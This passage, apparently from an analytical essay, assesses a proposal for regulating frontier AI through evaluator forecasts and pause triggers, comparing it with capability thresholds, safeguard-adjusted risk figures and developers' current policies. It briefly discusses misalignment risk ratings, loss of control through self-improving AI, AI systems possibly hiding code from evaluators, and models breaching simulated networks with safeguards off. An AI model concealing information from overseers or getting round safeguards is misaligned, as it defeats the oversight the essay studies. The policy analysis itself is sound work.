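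A good average Brier score is little evidence that an evaluator forecasts rare disasters well. If an event has a 10% risk, an evaluator that always forecasts 0% scores only 0.01 worse on average than one that correctly forecasts 10%. That difference is smaller than the gap between the scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but if a 10% forecast triggers a pause, only the correct evaluator would trigger it.

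ForecastBench also can't show whether inside access helps, since its questions don't draw on companies' private records. Even forecasters with inside access can see only so far ahead. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* suggests that useful forecasts in geopolitics reach perhaps a few years ahead, and that the limit for AI may be much shorter. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is hard to bound the risk of losing control of AI even over months, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve themselves will suddenly become far more capable.

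### Testing evaluators on smaller events

Since disasters are too rare to test the evaluators, Abaluck would test them on more frequent outcomes, such as when new models are released, how unreleased models score on benchmarks, whether minor security incidents occur and how well AI systems persuade people to do things. Another test would be to estimate how much a model can speed up the training of other models. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made training a small neural network about 52 times faster, while a skilled person made it four times faster.

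These tests would show whether the evaluators are calibrated on such questions and whether inside information gives them an advantage over public forecasts. Abaluck also wants the tests done before the forecasts have any regulatory force. At that stage, an evaluator can't improve its score by steering the regulator, because the regulator isn't yet acting on its forecasts.

Testing evaluators on small events doesn't test their estimates of how often those events would lead to disaster. Suppose two evaluators both correctly forecast a 30% chance that a model will learn to carry out some dangerous laboratory task, so both pass the test. One thinks this would lead to a disaster 1% of the time, and the other thinks 50%. Ignoring other routes to disaster, their forecasts of disaster are 0.3% and 15%, so only the second would set off a 10% trigger.

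A pause would also remove some of the events used to test forecasts. If companies stop developing new models, there are no release dates or new benchmark scores to forecast, just when the regulator needs to know whether to trust the forecast used to decide on resuming. Tests on existing models could continue, including biology and persuasion tests and Abaluck's suggested measurements of how much a model speeds up the training of older models.

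### Knowing what a pause would achieve

Abaluck concedes that regulators would ideally have forecasts of how each possible response would change the risk. The proposal leaves these out because they would depend heavily on the details of the response. The forecasts it includes are, in Abaluck's words, "more informative that some action is needed", but don't identify the right action.

The evaluators could also forecast the risk under a pause, since the proposal already names a pause, with a rule for ending it, as the default response. (The guardrail in Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI similarly compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it.) Without that second forecast, the regulator can't tell a pause that removes most of the danger from one that only moves development to companies outside the regulator's reach. Attackers may adapt too. The essay on the forecasting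 community points out that strong defences against biological weapons could lead an attacker to choose another weapon, in which case a forecast of biological attacks would fall by more than the total risk.

That essay proposes a less drastic use of forecasts. A donor might promise $100 million if an AI-enabled cyberattack causes more than $1 billion in damage, and release the money early if a trusted forecast of such an attack reaches a level such as 5%, 50% or 75%. A false alarm would then cost money but wouldn't stop anyone's research. Forecasters would still need to state whether their forecast assumes that the donor has released the money. Markets may also be a poor source of forecasts for the worst outcomes because, as a reader comments under the essay, nobody can collect the winnings from a bet on human extinction.

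### Triggers based on measured capabilities

Abaluck contrasts the proposal with the if-then commitments that Holden Karnofsky described in 2024. Under such a commitment, a developer promises to put particular safeguards in place if a model shows a certain dangerous capability. Developers' safety frameworks use similar thresholds. The main advantage of these triggers is that intervening doesn't change what was measured. A model that can break into a company network in a test can still do so after a pause, and other people can repeat the test.

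A recent example is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It describes attacks on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. The conditions favoured the models, since there were no active defenders and a setup error gave them extra access.

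The results also illustrate how measured capabilities can arrive with little warning, which is their main weakness as triggers. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then spent five months building the harder one, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

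Developers can allow for this by setting the threshold below the dangerous level, but they need a forecast to decide how far below. Suppose a model's test score rises by five points a month, the developer tests every three months, and new safeguards take two months to install. The score could rise 25 points in those five months, so the threshold should be at least 25 points below the dangerous level. If the score starts to rise by ten points a month, the margin needs to be 50 points. A capability trigger therefore also relies on a forecast, but it is a forecast of test scores, which the developer can soon check.

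Tests can also stop being informative. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate research have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. The evaluation organisation METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So even when a threshold is based on capabilities, people can dispute whether a model has reached it.

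Sometimes reassuring evidence becomes available only after a model's release. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR found the argument's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion, because evaluations since the release suggested that the model wasn't capable enough to cause such a catastrophe.

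### Risk before and after safeguards

Two systems can have the same risk for different reasons. Suppose one has a 40% risk without safeguards, and its safeguards remove 90% of that risk. Another has no safeguards but can do so little that its risk is 4%. A report that gives only the final figure would list both at 4%. If the safeguards failed, the first system's risk would rise to 40%. The second system's risk may no longer be low once its developer makes it more capable.

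A trigger for pausing an AI system should be based on the forecast risk with the safeguards that will actually be in place, because that is the risk of letting the system run. A trigger for requiring safeguards should be based on the risk without them, so an overseer who uses both triggers needs both forecasts.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate claims about how likely its models are to be misaligned (to pursue aims their developers did not intend) and how likely Anthropic is to prevent the resulting harm. It combines these in an overall rating, which rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that it was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They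 gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's models therefore resembled the second system more than the first, but readers couldn't tell this from the "low" rating alone.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for its tests, and it notes that the results don't show how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use. The tests are good evidence of what the models could do if someone got around the safeguards, but they don't measure how hard that would be. OpenAI rates the cyber capability of both models as "Critical", and AISI regards its own results as evidence for that rating, according to Constantin. GPT-6.2 Astra already had the rating when it launched in November, so the rating did not by itself prevent a release.

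A figure for the risk after safeguards also assumes that the safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not cover contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Suppose a tenth of the use of the example system with a 40% risk bypasses the safeguards, and risk is proportional to use. The true risk is then 7.6%, almost double the reported 4%. An overseer who knew only the 4% figure couldn't work out how much such a gap raised the risk.

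### What developers do now

Anthropic's recent decisions don't follow a forecast trigger of the kind Abaluck proposes. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the delay is to last six weeks, but that Amodei may extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". To give a single probability of harm from the new model, an outside forecaster would first have to guess what would satisfy Anthropic.

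Anthropic's rule is also less fixed than it once was. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that the third version of the company's safety policy abandoned a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic plans to publish a further policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

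The closest existing arrangement to Abaluck's inside access uses human evaluators. In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Abaluck's evaluators would avoid the last problem, because the law would require companies to give them access and to obtain authorisation for risky training runs. Companies, or the AI systems they are developing, might still hide information. Abaluck proposes audits and heavy penalties for companies that do so, but accepts that it is probably impossible to guarantee that AI systems never hide code.

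Secrecy is harder to deal with. Abaluck would protect companies' secrets by letting the evaluators release only their probabilities, along with sealed explanations for the regulator. Cotra, by contrast, argues that companies' current safety claims are too imprecise to verify, and that outside scientists need to see as much of the underlying evidence as possible so that they can judge both the evaluators and the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how difficult such access is even when a company cooperates. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If an evaluator's forecast of 15% halted an entire industry, outside scientists would similarly see the number but not the reasons for it.
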